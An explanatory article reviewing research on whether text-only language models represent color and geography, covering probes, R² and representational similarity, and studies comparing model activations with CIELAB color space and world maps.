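# What language models trained only on text learn about color, space and the physical world

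## What text-only models are and how their knowledge of the world is tested

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and for some years most such models learned only from text. Such a model can correctly answer that orange is closer to red than to blue, although its training included no images. It can also place Lisbon west of Madrid and predict that a dropped glass will break, things that people learn largely by looking and handling. Scholars have argued for decades over what a system could learn from text alone. When Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues studied color in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), they noted that few studies had tested the question by experiment, though many now have.

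Text-only models are of interest partly because some people hold that a machine must perceive and act about as well as an animal does before it can develop general intelligence. One premise behind this view is that knowledge of the physical world has to come through the senses. A text-only model tests this premise fairly directly, since whatever it gets right about color or space it got from words. Success weakens the premise for that piece of knowledge, but it does not affect the separate claims that bodily skill, or meaning itself, depends on having a body. Someone can also accept that intelligence requires grounding without accepting that it requires a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues for this position and leaves open whether text alone can provide the grounding.

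Grounding is a connection between words and what they are about, made through perception, action or reference. Animal-style grounding is the kind a system acquires by sensing and acting in the world itself.

### Learning from text

In next-word prediction, a language model repeatedly guesses the next word across an enormous body of writing. Training software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software compares this guess with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the right token a little more probable in that context. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), models like GPT-3 have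 more than a hundred billion parameters and are trained on hundreds of billions of words. Although this training doesn't target color specifically, a model that has to continue "she mixed red and yellow paint and got" will guess better if something inside it registers how orange relates to red and yellow. Some older models, including BERT and RoBERTa, are trained to fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence instead of predicting what comes next.

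Parameters stay fixed after training, but activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input, change with each input. A network consists of layers, and at each layer every token has its own list of activations, 4,096 numbers long in the smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest. Together these lists form the model's internal representation of the input. Activations depend on context, so "orange" has a different list in a sentence about paint than in one about juice. To find out what information Llama-2 held about a place, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the place's name through the model and saved the activations on the name's last token at each layer.

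A static word embedding is one fixed list of numbers per word, computed from which words occur near which, so "orange" has the same list in every sentence. The simplest version that Abdou and colleagues used records, for each color word, how much more often than chance every other word in the vocabulary appears within one, two or three words of it. Their other static embedding, fastText, compresses similar information into a much shorter list. Researchers include these simple methods as a baseline. If a static embedding already places "orange" near "red", basic statistics about neighboring words are enough to capture that similarity, and researchers can credit a large network only with what it adds.

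### Which models count as text-only

A text-only model is trained on text, with no images, audio or sensor readings. Examples include Pythia, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. Pythia is a family of research models that are small by current standards. Its training text, a corpus called the Pile, is public, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so anyone can look up what the models were trained on. Meta's Llama-2 has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. GPT-3.5 is the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT; outsiders can query it but cannot inspect its activations. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini models are multimodal, meaning their training data also included images or other non-text data.

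Even when a question is purely verbal, a multimodal model answers it using parameters that were trained partly on pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how models that combine vision and language encode pictures and captions as lists of numbers in one shared space, where a picture and a caption with related content end up close together. If such a model ranks orange next to red, nobody can tell from the answer whether it learned this from sentences or photographs.

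The text-only requirement excludes the strongest systems of 2026. All current Claude models accept images, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists images as an input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) already described that model as natively multimodal.

Comparing an older text-only model with a newer multimodal one does not reliably show what training on images adds. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how strongly people experience various words by sight, and correlated the ratings with those of human volunteers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked the words in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. GPT-3.5, the text-only model, reached 0.27, and GPT-4, the multimodal one, reached 0.76.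 The gain may not come from the images, because agreement on how much a word involves the feet and legs also rose, from 0.38 to 0.58, and OpenAI had published little about what else had changed between the two models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the images is hard to isolate.

The clean evidence about what models can learn from text alone comes from older models that are weak by current standards. If a small text-only model gets the layout of colors right, text was enough to learn it. An error is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing from text or the model may have been too small to extract it.

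"Text" also covers more than prose. The web is full of color codes, six-digit labels that specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix. Red is #FF0000, orange #FFA500 and blue #0000FF. In ordinary numbers, orange is 255 parts red, 165 green and no blue. If the codes are treated as points in space, orange lies 165 units from red and about 397 from blue, so arithmetic on written symbols is enough to show that orange is closer to red. Encyclopedia entries give latitudes and longitudes, and programmers publish drawing code in which a line of text specifies a circle, its center and its fill. A model trained only on text therefore has no perception of its own, but it does have a vast written record of what people perceived and measured. A good result from such a model does not by itself show that ordinary descriptive prose would have been enough.

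### Presence, use and reference

People often sum up experiments on these models in phrases like "the model knows where Paris is", which combine three separate questions. The first is presence, or whether the activations carry the structure of colors or places, such as orange lying between red and yellow or Paris lying north of Madrid. The second is use, or whether the model's output depends on that structure. The third is reference, or whether the word "orange" in the output stands for anything.

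A model can contain information that has no effect on its answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which a model chooses between 0 and 1 by outputting the option with the higher score. The score for 0 is always 0. The score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0, and −1 when the right answer is 1. Since 0 is higher than both, the model outputs 0 every time and is wrong on half the trials, even though the score for 1 always reveals the right answer. Conversely, a model might answer correctly that orange is closer to red because that exact sentence occurred in its training text, even if it has no internal representation of how colors are arranged.

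Whether a model's words refer to things in the world is harder to measure. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two copies of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants crossing some sand happen to trace one copy. Luke, who is taking a logic class and has just read the sentence in a very short article, texts you the other. The sentence is false, since it was Gödel who proved incompleteness. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to history, since Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. Luke's knowledge cannot explain it, because the one substantive thing he believes about Peano is wrong. A language model's training text has the same history, so its words may refer too, though Mandelkern and Linzen do not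 claim to have settled the matter. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker borrows a word's referent only by intending to use the word as others do.

If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a word can refer to something even when its user knows almost nothing correct about it. A rich and accurate internal map also does not guarantee reference. This is one reason Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding. Referential grounding ties "Paris" to the city. Sensorimotor grounding ties "football" to stored experiences of kicking and of seeing a pitch. Relational grounding ties "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male", and a text-only model has plenty of material for that. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) makes a similar distinction between the words and their relations, which text contains, and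 the perceived content, which is in whoever receives the words.

Most experiments do not address reference. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), Pavlick proposes a narrower question that data can answer, namely whether the concepts in an ungrounded model differ measurably from those in a grounded one. If they do not, she sees little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the questions at hand.

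### Probes, R² and representational similarity

The most common tool for testing whether a network's activations contain information about a property is the probe, a second, much simpler model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict the property from those activations. Suppose a network had only two activations per city name, and a probe fitted on a few hundred cities predicted latitude as 20 times the first activation plus 10 times the second. The researcher then applies this rule to cities left out of the fitting. The activations below are invented and the latitudes are rounded.

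| City | First activation | Second activation | Predicted latitude | True latitude | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | 1.0 | 1.2 | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Madrid | 1.5 | 1.2 | 42 | 40 | 4 |
| Kraków | 1.9 | 0.9 | 47 | 50 | 9 |

R² compares the probe's squared errors with those from guessing the average latitude for every city. The probe's squared errors add up to 17. Guessing the average, 40, gives 100 + 0 + 100 = 200. R² is therefore 1 − 17/200, or 0.915, so the probe explains about 92 percent of the variation in latitude. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. A probe that got Madrid right but swapped Cairo and Kraków would score 1 − 800/200 = −3, which is worse than guessing the average.

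Real probes have far more than two weights. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for Llama-2 had thousands for each coordinate, one per activation in a layer. A probe with that many weights can memorize much of its training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights W that minimize ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the activations, one row per place, and Y holds the true coordinates. The first term is the total squared error, and the second penalizes large weights by an amount that λ controls.

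Another safeguard is to shuffle the answers, so that each city gets some other city's latitude, and fit the probe again. The gap between the real score and the shuffled score is the probe's selectivity, and a small gap suggests that the probe is memorizing. Barez and colleagues also advise keeping probes simple, because a complicated probe may compute the property itself and, in the worst case, derive its answers from noise. They warn against reading much into a low score, because the model may represent the property in a form the probe cannot detect.

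A high probe score shows only that the information is present in the network. To learn whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the network's activations. In amnesic probing, they remove the part of the activations that lies along the direction the probe found and check whether the model's answers get worse. In activation patching, they copy that part from one run into another, for example from a run on Oslo into a run on Cairo, and check whether the answers about Cairo shift north. If the answers change, the model probably uses the information, although the removal may have damaged neighboring information too. If they don't change, the model may still use it, since a network can hold the same information in several places.

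Representational similarity analysis needs no fitting. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) presents it as a way to compare brain activity with computational models, and the same method works for language models. The researcher measures the distance between every pair of items in each system, then checks whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order. Only the order matters, so the distances can be in different units. Suppose people judge red and orange to be 3 units apart, red and blue 8, and orange and blue 9, while the distances in a model's activations are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Three distances allow three comparisons of which is larger. People and model agree on two and disagree on one, so Kendall's τ, a common measure of rank agreement, is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, on a scale from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (full agreement).

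The two methods can give quite different results for the same model. A word's activations encode grammar, topic and tone as well as color, and a probe can pick out the few directions that matter for color. Representational similarity analysis normally counts every activation, so a model can arrange colors accurately and still get a modest score. Even a perfect score doesn't show that each word is in the right place. If every color word moved one step around an evenly spaced color wheel, so that "red" sat where orange belongs and "orange" where yellow belongs, the distances between the words would stay the same and τ would still be 1.

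## Color: comparing word representations with human color space

To test whether a model arranges colors the way people do, most researchers compare it with CIELAB, a color space in which every color has three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its position between green and red, and b for its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colors in this space roughly tracks how different they look to people. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives about 2.3 as the smallest distance people can notice under controlled conditions.

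Screen color codes don't have this property. In those codes, pure red, green and blue are all about 361 units from one another, whereas in CIELAB green is about 259 units from blue and only 171 from red. CIELAB is itself an approximation and works best for small differences, but studies of color words mostly compare colors as far apart as red and blue.

### The founding study

Abdou and colleagues took their human data from a lexicon of American English color names. To build it, 51 speakers gave a one-word name to each of 330 uniform color chips covering the range of visible colors. The speakers used 122 different words, some as unusual as "seafoam" and "puke". Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common, which include basic terms such as red, blue and black, and others such as maroon, peach, olive and lavender. They placed each word in CIELAB at the average position of the chips that speakers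 gave that name.

The three language models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. ELECTRA learns by detecting words that another program has swapped into a sentence. To keep the context equal, Abdou and colleagues put every color word into the same 366 short sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", and averaged the activations. They also tried random sentences from the web and the color words on their own.

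In the similarity analysis, BERT's best layer reached a Kendall's τ of 0.24, so it agreed with CIELAB on about 62% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for the controlled sentences alongside the static baselines, which have no layers. The last column gives linear probe scores.

| Source of the word representations | τ, best layer | τ, average over layers | Linear map, best layer |
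|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counts, 1 word either side | 0.14 | – | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence counts, 2 words | 0.11 | – | 0.70 |
| Co-occurrence counts, 3 words | 0.17 | – | 0.71 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 |
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

RoBERTa's τ averaged 0.14 across its layers in the same sentences. RoBERTa also had the highest τ in the study, 0.33, but this was for isolated words, where scores varied widely from layer to layer and averaged close to zero.

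These correlations are modest but probably real. Most of the language models' layers correlated significantly with CIELAB, as did fastText and the three-word counts. The correlations were no longer significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled which color went with which word. The agreement is mostly in how colors fall into broad groups. In both BERT and CIELAB, the nearest neighbors of "violet" include purple, lavender and pink, and the furthest include olive, black and gray, but the order within each group often differs. Eighteen words are too few to show much finer structure.

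Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the layout of colors markedly better than simple word statistics do, but the similarity scores give little support for "markedly". BERT's 0.24 comes from the best of about two dozen layers, while fastText has only one representation, and fastText scores higher than BERT's average over layers. Size did matter within the BERT family, where the best τ rose from 0.08 for the smallest model to 0.16 for a mid-sized one and 0.24 for the largest. But the smallest BERT did worse than plain counts, so the information that places "orange" near "red" seems to be present already in which words occur near each other.

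### What the linear map can show

The linear map gave much higher scores, and people quote them more often. Each data point is a chip, which Abdou and colleagues represented by averaging the representations of the names people gave it, weighted by how many people used each name. They trained a linear probe to predict the chip's CIELAB coordinates and tested it on chips left out of training. The scores are selectivities, and for the control they shuffled the chips' coordinates.

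The gap between 0.70–0.72 for the simple methods and 0.76–0.78 for the language models may be weaker evidence than it looks, both that word statistics account for most of the match with human color space and that language models add to it. Every chip is a blend of the same 18 word representations, in proportions set by how often sighted speakers used each word for it. A linear map turns a blend of words into the same blend of mapped words, so it only has to send each of the 18 words to a good spot in CIELAB. With hundreds of numbers per word, it could do this even if the numbers were random. A chip that 40 speakers called "blue" and 11 called "turquoise" would then land about four-fifths of the way from the turquoise spot to the blue one, which is a decent guess that doesn't depend on anything the language model learned.

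Leaving out chips doesn't prevent this, because the left-out chips have the same 18 names. The shuffled control doesn't rule it out either, since shuffling breaks the link between names and colors that people provided. The probe's training does penalize large weights, so a convenient arrangement of the words still helps a little, which may be why the scores differ at all. A stricter test would leave out whole words, so that the probe had to place "orange" without having seen any chip called orange. Without that test, the similarity analysis is the better evidence from this study, although its numbers are less impressive.

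Abdou and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on VisualBERT and VideoBERT, which are trained on text plus images or video, and found no major difference from the text-only models. Either the images added little to how these models arranged color words, or the measurements were too coarse to detect their effect.

### Why warm colors fare better

Representations of yellow, orange and red matched CIELAB more closely than those of blue and green, in both analyses and across models. Abdou and colleagues connect this with a 2017 study by Gibson and colleagues, who found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colors more efficiently than cool ones. Gibson and colleagues argue that this is because the things people care about, such as food and other people, tend to be warm-colored, while sky, water and foliage form the background. If people talk about warm colors more precisely, text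 should contain better information about them.

To test this, Abdou and colleagues calculated each chip's surprisal, which measures how hard it is for a listener to pick out the chip from its name. For a chip c, it is the sum over names w of P(w|c) · log(1/P(c|w)). If everyone calls a certain chip "green", and "green" fits 64 chips equally well, the chip's surprisal is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. If "yellow" fits only 8 chips, each has a surprisal of 3 bits. The probe placed high-surprisal chips less accurately, but the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.17. Part of this correlation may come from the design, because the probe has to put all chips that everyone calls "green" in the same spot, and a broader name makes for larger errors regardless of what the model has learned. The design can't fully explain the warm advantage, though, since that also appears in the similarity analysis, which has one point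 per word.

Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched CIELAB less well, presumably because such phrases contain little information about how anything looks. Color words that describe many different nouns matched it better. Those that occur more often in outright statements, such as "the banana is yellow", did not match it measurably better.

### Descriptions beyond the basic color words

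Eighteen common words are an easy case. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) covers a harder one, using 953,522 pairs of colors and English names collected from a website where anyone can name a color. The names are up to five words long and include "red pine brown", "mysterious skyscape" and "mathematically perfect purple". The researchers scored each name for concreteness and subjectivity, then repeated the linear map with BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and fastText.

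The match with color space was low, and it fell as names became more subjective. FastText again compared well with the language models. BERT's average score was 0.40 for names that contain a color word and 0.38 for names that don't. Loyola and colleagues suggest that models may need grounding to handle subjective color names.

An explanation at least as plausible is that this test is harder, which probably accounts for some of the drop from about 0.75 to 0.40. Nearly every name here is different, so the probe has to handle new names, which the 330-chip test never required. It is also unclear how well a sighted person would do, because nobody can tell from the words "mysterious skyscape" which color the website's user was looking at.

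In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) estimated how often a color can be recovered from its description alone. They used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three color chips and a listener who sees the same three has to pick it. "Darkish red" is enough to identify the chip if the other two are green, but it fits many reds. Cheng and Cotterell estimated that no method could recover the intended color from the words alone in more than about 70 percent of rounds, even if guesses within a fifth of the length of a CIELAB axis count as correct. Three text-only models and three models trained on images all stayed below that limit. Vision doesn't help here, because the missing information is in the other two chips. So when a representation of a color description matches color space imperfectly, some of the mismatch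 is due to what the description leaves out.

Loyola and colleagues also ran a test that required no color coordinates. They gave the models several examples of the form "one color is darker than another", then a new pair with the comparative left blank, and checked how high the right word ranked among the models' guesses. The models did surprisingly well, and it hardly mattered how subjective the color descriptions were, as in "rotten meat red", which is darker than "ripe red pepper". The wording of some pairs hints at the answer, such as "light forest greenish", which is lighter than "dead field green". Still, the result suggests that models can compare colors even when a linear probe fails to recover their exact positions.

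### Hue circles in larger models

People perceive hue, the property that distinguishes red from green or blue, as a circle. Colors sorted by wavelength form a line from red to violet, and the circle closes only because people see purple as lying between blue and red.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found such a circle in a commercial OpenAI model that converts a passage of text into a list of 3,072 numbers. They put color names into the sentence "The color of the object is …" followed by a question about its color, and reduced the lists to the three directions along which they varied most. The names formed a bent loop running from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*,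 attribute the circular shape of several concepts, including hue, to word co-occurrence.

The colors are in the right order along the loop, but their spacing is less convincing. Modell and colleagues compared distances along the loop with angles on an even color wheel and called the match only "weakly plausible", whereas the correlation for dates of the year was 0.97. They had also removed pale and very bright colors, names that mainly refer to fruits or gemstones, and some outliers, so the loop describes vivid colors with straightforward names.

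Training on images also produces an uneven circle of hues. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues form a closed loop in which all those that English speakers call "green" bunch together, and attributes this to the influence of words. But the paper compares the loop with the HSV wheel, which is computed from RGB values and gives green a wide arc that looks fairly uniform to people. Some of the bunching may therefore match how people see color.

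Word representations can form a neat loop in three selected directions and still match human color space poorly overall. Loyola and colleagues (2026) compared CIELAB with every layer of five text-only models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using a score that is 1 when two tables of pairwise similarities match perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On samples of 122 English color descriptions, the best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26 and the final layers between 0.08 and 0.17. Descriptions that contain a basic color term, such as "bright red", scored three to four times higher than those without one, such as "dull teal". Shared words may explain much of this difference, since "dark green" and "light green" have a word in common and are also similar colors.

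In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the best match to human color space came at layer 0, which is in effect a static word embedding because the network has not yet processed any context. As with fastText in 2021, the simplest representation did at least as well as the more complex ones.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that these models learn how languages organize color words, not how people perceive colors. The models represented colors fairly similarly across ten languages, especially in the early layers, so the findings are not specific to English. But the evidence does not fully support the claim about perception. A linear probe on Mistral's sixth layer distinguished warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. The activations clearly contain information about hue, and the similarity scores may be low only because the activations also encode many other things.

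### Naming colors from numbers

Researchers can also ask a model to name colors instead of examining its activations. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave 39 models the same 330 chips, written as amounts of red, green and blue, and had them choose among English color terms. Many models, some with billions of parameters, drew the boundaries between colors quite differently from English speakers. Large models that had gone through instruction tuning, a later stage of training on requests and good responses, generally did better. Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came closest, but both are multimodal, so their results are weak evidence about what models can learn from text alone.

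The text-only model Olmo 2 32B is more informative because Imel and Zaslavsky could follow it through training. Its agreement with English color naming rose only slightly while it learned to predict text, and rose most during instruction tuning. The model may have had much of the information before instruction tuning without applying it to the task, though instruction tuning could also have taught it something new about colors.

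Multimodal models can take a color chip as a picture instead of three numbers, but for the larger models this didn't help and sometimes made their results worse. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the choice of language model affects how a system names colors, independently of its visual component. The five systems in that study named typical examples of each color well but did much worse on the colors in between.

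Imel and Zaslavsky then tested whether models merely repeat English color-naming habits. They gave a model number triples labeled with invented words such as "tovo" and "feglu", without mentioning color, and had it label all 330 chips. A sample of those answers became the examples for the next round. The labels started out random and settled into compact groups that resemble the color terms of real languages. Gemini produced systems as varied as human ones, while the other three models drifted toward systems with few distinctions. This shows that a model can form sensible categories from numbers, but not that it has an internal color space, since colors with numerically close triples mostly look alike anyway.

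When Imel and Zaslavsky gave colors as CIELAB coordinates instead of screen codes, every model struggled. CIELAB follows human perception more closely, so a model that relied on perceived similarity should have done at least as well with it. The models probably struggled because CIELAB coordinates are much rarer online than screen codes. Gemini also had trouble sorting circles described by a radius and an angle. Imel and Zaslavsky note that hardly any online text would connect such numbers with how the circles look.

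Even the hue circle may partly reflect hex color codes, because Modell and colleagues took their color names from a survey by the cartoonist Randall Munroe, who published the names online in 2010 with a code next to each. The codes could help the plain co-occurrence counts of 2021 much less, where the best τ was 0.17, because in those counts #FFA500 is just another word with no numerical relation to #FF0000.

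## Geography: reading coordinates out of a model's activations

Place names are in some respects a better test than color words. A place's coordinates are on record, so researchers can check a model without a perceptual scale like CIELAB. There are also tens of thousands of well-known places, so researchers can fit a probe on some names and test it on others, which the founding color study could not do with its 18 words. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with Llama-2, and their probes explained about 90 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude among the held-out places. Others have since reproduced this figure, but they disagree about what it shows about the model, because much simpler methods also predict locations fairly well.

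### Maps from newspapers and small models

The idea that text contains geographic information is older than large language models. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) examined mentions of 50 large American cities in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*, using samples of three to five million words from each newspaper in the mid-1990s. Its method, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word. Two cities get similar numbers if they appear with similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. A second program then arranged the cities in two dimensions so that similar ones lay close together. Neither program was given any geographic coordinates.

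The sheets correlated modestly with the real map, at 0.53 for the one based on the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) points out that such a sheet can't distinguish north from south or east from west, since flipping it leaves every distance unchanged. A probe avoids this problem because the researcher fits it to real coordinates, but that also means some of the geography in its map comes from the researcher.

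In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) put the names of 3,527 cities into simple sentences such as "He lives in X", ran them through BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and fitted probes to predict each city's position from the models' activations. The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, which is often close enough to get the continent right but not much more. For comparison, they also probed Word2Vec, a static word embedding. Relative to probes fitted to shuffled coordinates, linear probes reduced the average error by 50 percent for Word2Vec, 45 percent for the smaller BERT, 56 percent for the larger BERT and 36 percent for GPT-2. With nonlinear probes, Word2Vec did best.

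Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode limited geographic information, but they also found that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones. The largest model they tested had about 345 million parameters, and the largest Llama-2 has some 200 times as many, so there was reason to expect bigger models to do better.

### Llama-2 and the map of the world

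Gurnee and Tegmark assembled 39,585 names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places, keeping only those whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They then fitted their probes to Llama-2's activations for these names. With A again standing for the activations and Y for the true coordinates, the best weights have an exact solution:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. With λ at zero this is ordinary linear regression.

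On held-out places, R² was 0.88 for the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 0.90 for the 13-billion model and 0.91 for the 70-billion model. R² was lower for smaller areas, at 0.80 to 0.86 for places within the United States and only 0.22 to 0.36 for schools, churches, bridges and the like within New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark expected the poor result for New York, since most of these places are obscure. They also got good results for dates, such as the years historical figures died.

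They take these findings as evidence that language models learn something more coherent than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Replacing the linear probe with a nonlinear one raised R² for places around the world by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the model represents location linearly. The probe's accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then leveled off, as if the model were working out the location in stages. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, so the information seems to be there whenever the model reads the name. However, putting ten random tokens before the name made the probe noticeably less accurate.

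The probes also worked on kinds of places they had not been fitted to. Gurnee and Tegmark measured each place's proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. A perfect score is 0 and chance is 0.5. When they left a whole category of places out of the fitting, the error for that category rose only from about 0.12 to 0.15. The same directions in the model's activations therefore seem to encode location for different kinds of places.

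From this they concluded only that Llama-2 has some of the basic ingredients of a world model. A full world model would let a system work out what happens when something changes, which a table of locations doesn't do, however accurate it is.

Latitude and longitude are an awkward target for a probe because 180° east and 180° west are the same line. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) instead fitted a probe to three-dimensional coordinates, treating each place as a point on a globe. With activations from Llama-3-8B, the average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured straight through the Earth. That average leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places, those for which the model failed to name the right country. The exclusion may matter, because the country could be most of what a probe needs to locate a place.

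Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. Suppose the activations contain no map, only a label for each place's country. A linear probe could then learn one latitude and longitude per label and put every Japanese place in the middle of Japan and every Portuguese place in the middle of Portugal. Its errors of a few hundred kilometers would be small compared with the 11,000 km between the two countries, so its R² would be excellent, but all the geography would have come from the probe's training data.

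To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The proximity error rose from about 0.07 to between 0.16 and 0.17, still far better than chance. The probes tended to place a missing country in the right direction from the center of the map but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents position itself, and noted that a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same pattern.

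### How far static embeddings get

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the comparison that the Llama-2 study left out. He used the same places, training and test split, and kind of probe, but replaced the activations with static word embeddings. He represented each name by averaging its words' embeddings, so no network combined the words in "St. Peter's Basilica" to identify a building in Rome. The probes still reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. His probes on Llama-2-7B activations reached 0.87, close to the published figure, and those on Pythia-2.8B reached 0.74.

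The words that help the probe are often ordinary. The embeddings closest to the names of eastern places include British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while the names of western places are closer to those of American universities. The similarity of a place name to a single word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. The next section covers the mathematics of why word statistics yield coordinates.

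Part of Llama-2's lead comes from identifying which place a name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed list of numbers, called an entity vector. Training adjusts this vector to predict the words around links to the article, as well as the other articles it shares links with. Entity vectors are still static, but each one used here belongs to one particular place. About 89 percent of the places have one, and the table compares the methods on held-out places from that group. The within-country correlation measures how well a probe orders places after subtracting each country's average.

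| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
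| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

By R², the entity vectors match Pythia and come within about 0.1 of Llama-2. Barenholtz emphasizes this result, but the median errors in the last column differ much more. Llama-2's median error is about 760 km, compared with about 2,450 km for the entity vectors, and Pythia's is half that of the entity vectors. Pythia can have the same R² as the entity vectors because R² uses squared errors, so one place that is off by 100 degrees counts as much as 2,500 places that are off by 2 degrees. Pythia evidently makes some very large mistakes and is much more precise on most other places.

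Barenholtz also measured how well country labels alone predict coordinates. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country produced an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any model. Replacing Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for each country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. A high R² for the whole world therefore mostly shows that the activations reveal the country, and is a poor measure of whether the model has a map.

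In another test, he subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything a linear formula could predict from the static embeddings. R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the embedding, while subtracting an equal amount of random variation hardly changed it. Most of the information the probe reads is therefore also in static embeddings, though much of this shared information is again just which country a place is in.

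Static embeddings also learn from text, so this finding, if anything, strengthens the claim that text contains geography. It shows that even a crude summary of which words occur together is enough to place cities roughly. But it counts against the further claim that a high probe score shows a network has gone beyond such associations and built a map.

### Unseen continents and places within countries

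When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places. R² was between −0.94 and −0.22 for the word embeddings and language models. The entity vectors had an R² of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude. The table gives the median errors in degrees.

| Continent left out | GloVe, latitude / longitude | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude |
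|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

This is a severe test because, with the Americas held out, almost no place in the probe's training data lies more than 20 degrees west of Greenwich, so the probe has to extrapolate to longitudes it was never fitted to. But extrapolation can't explain every failure. Europe lies between the Americas and Asia, at latitudes that both reach, and the probe on Llama-2 still missed Europe's latitudes by 34 degrees, roughly the distance from Paris to the southern Sahara.

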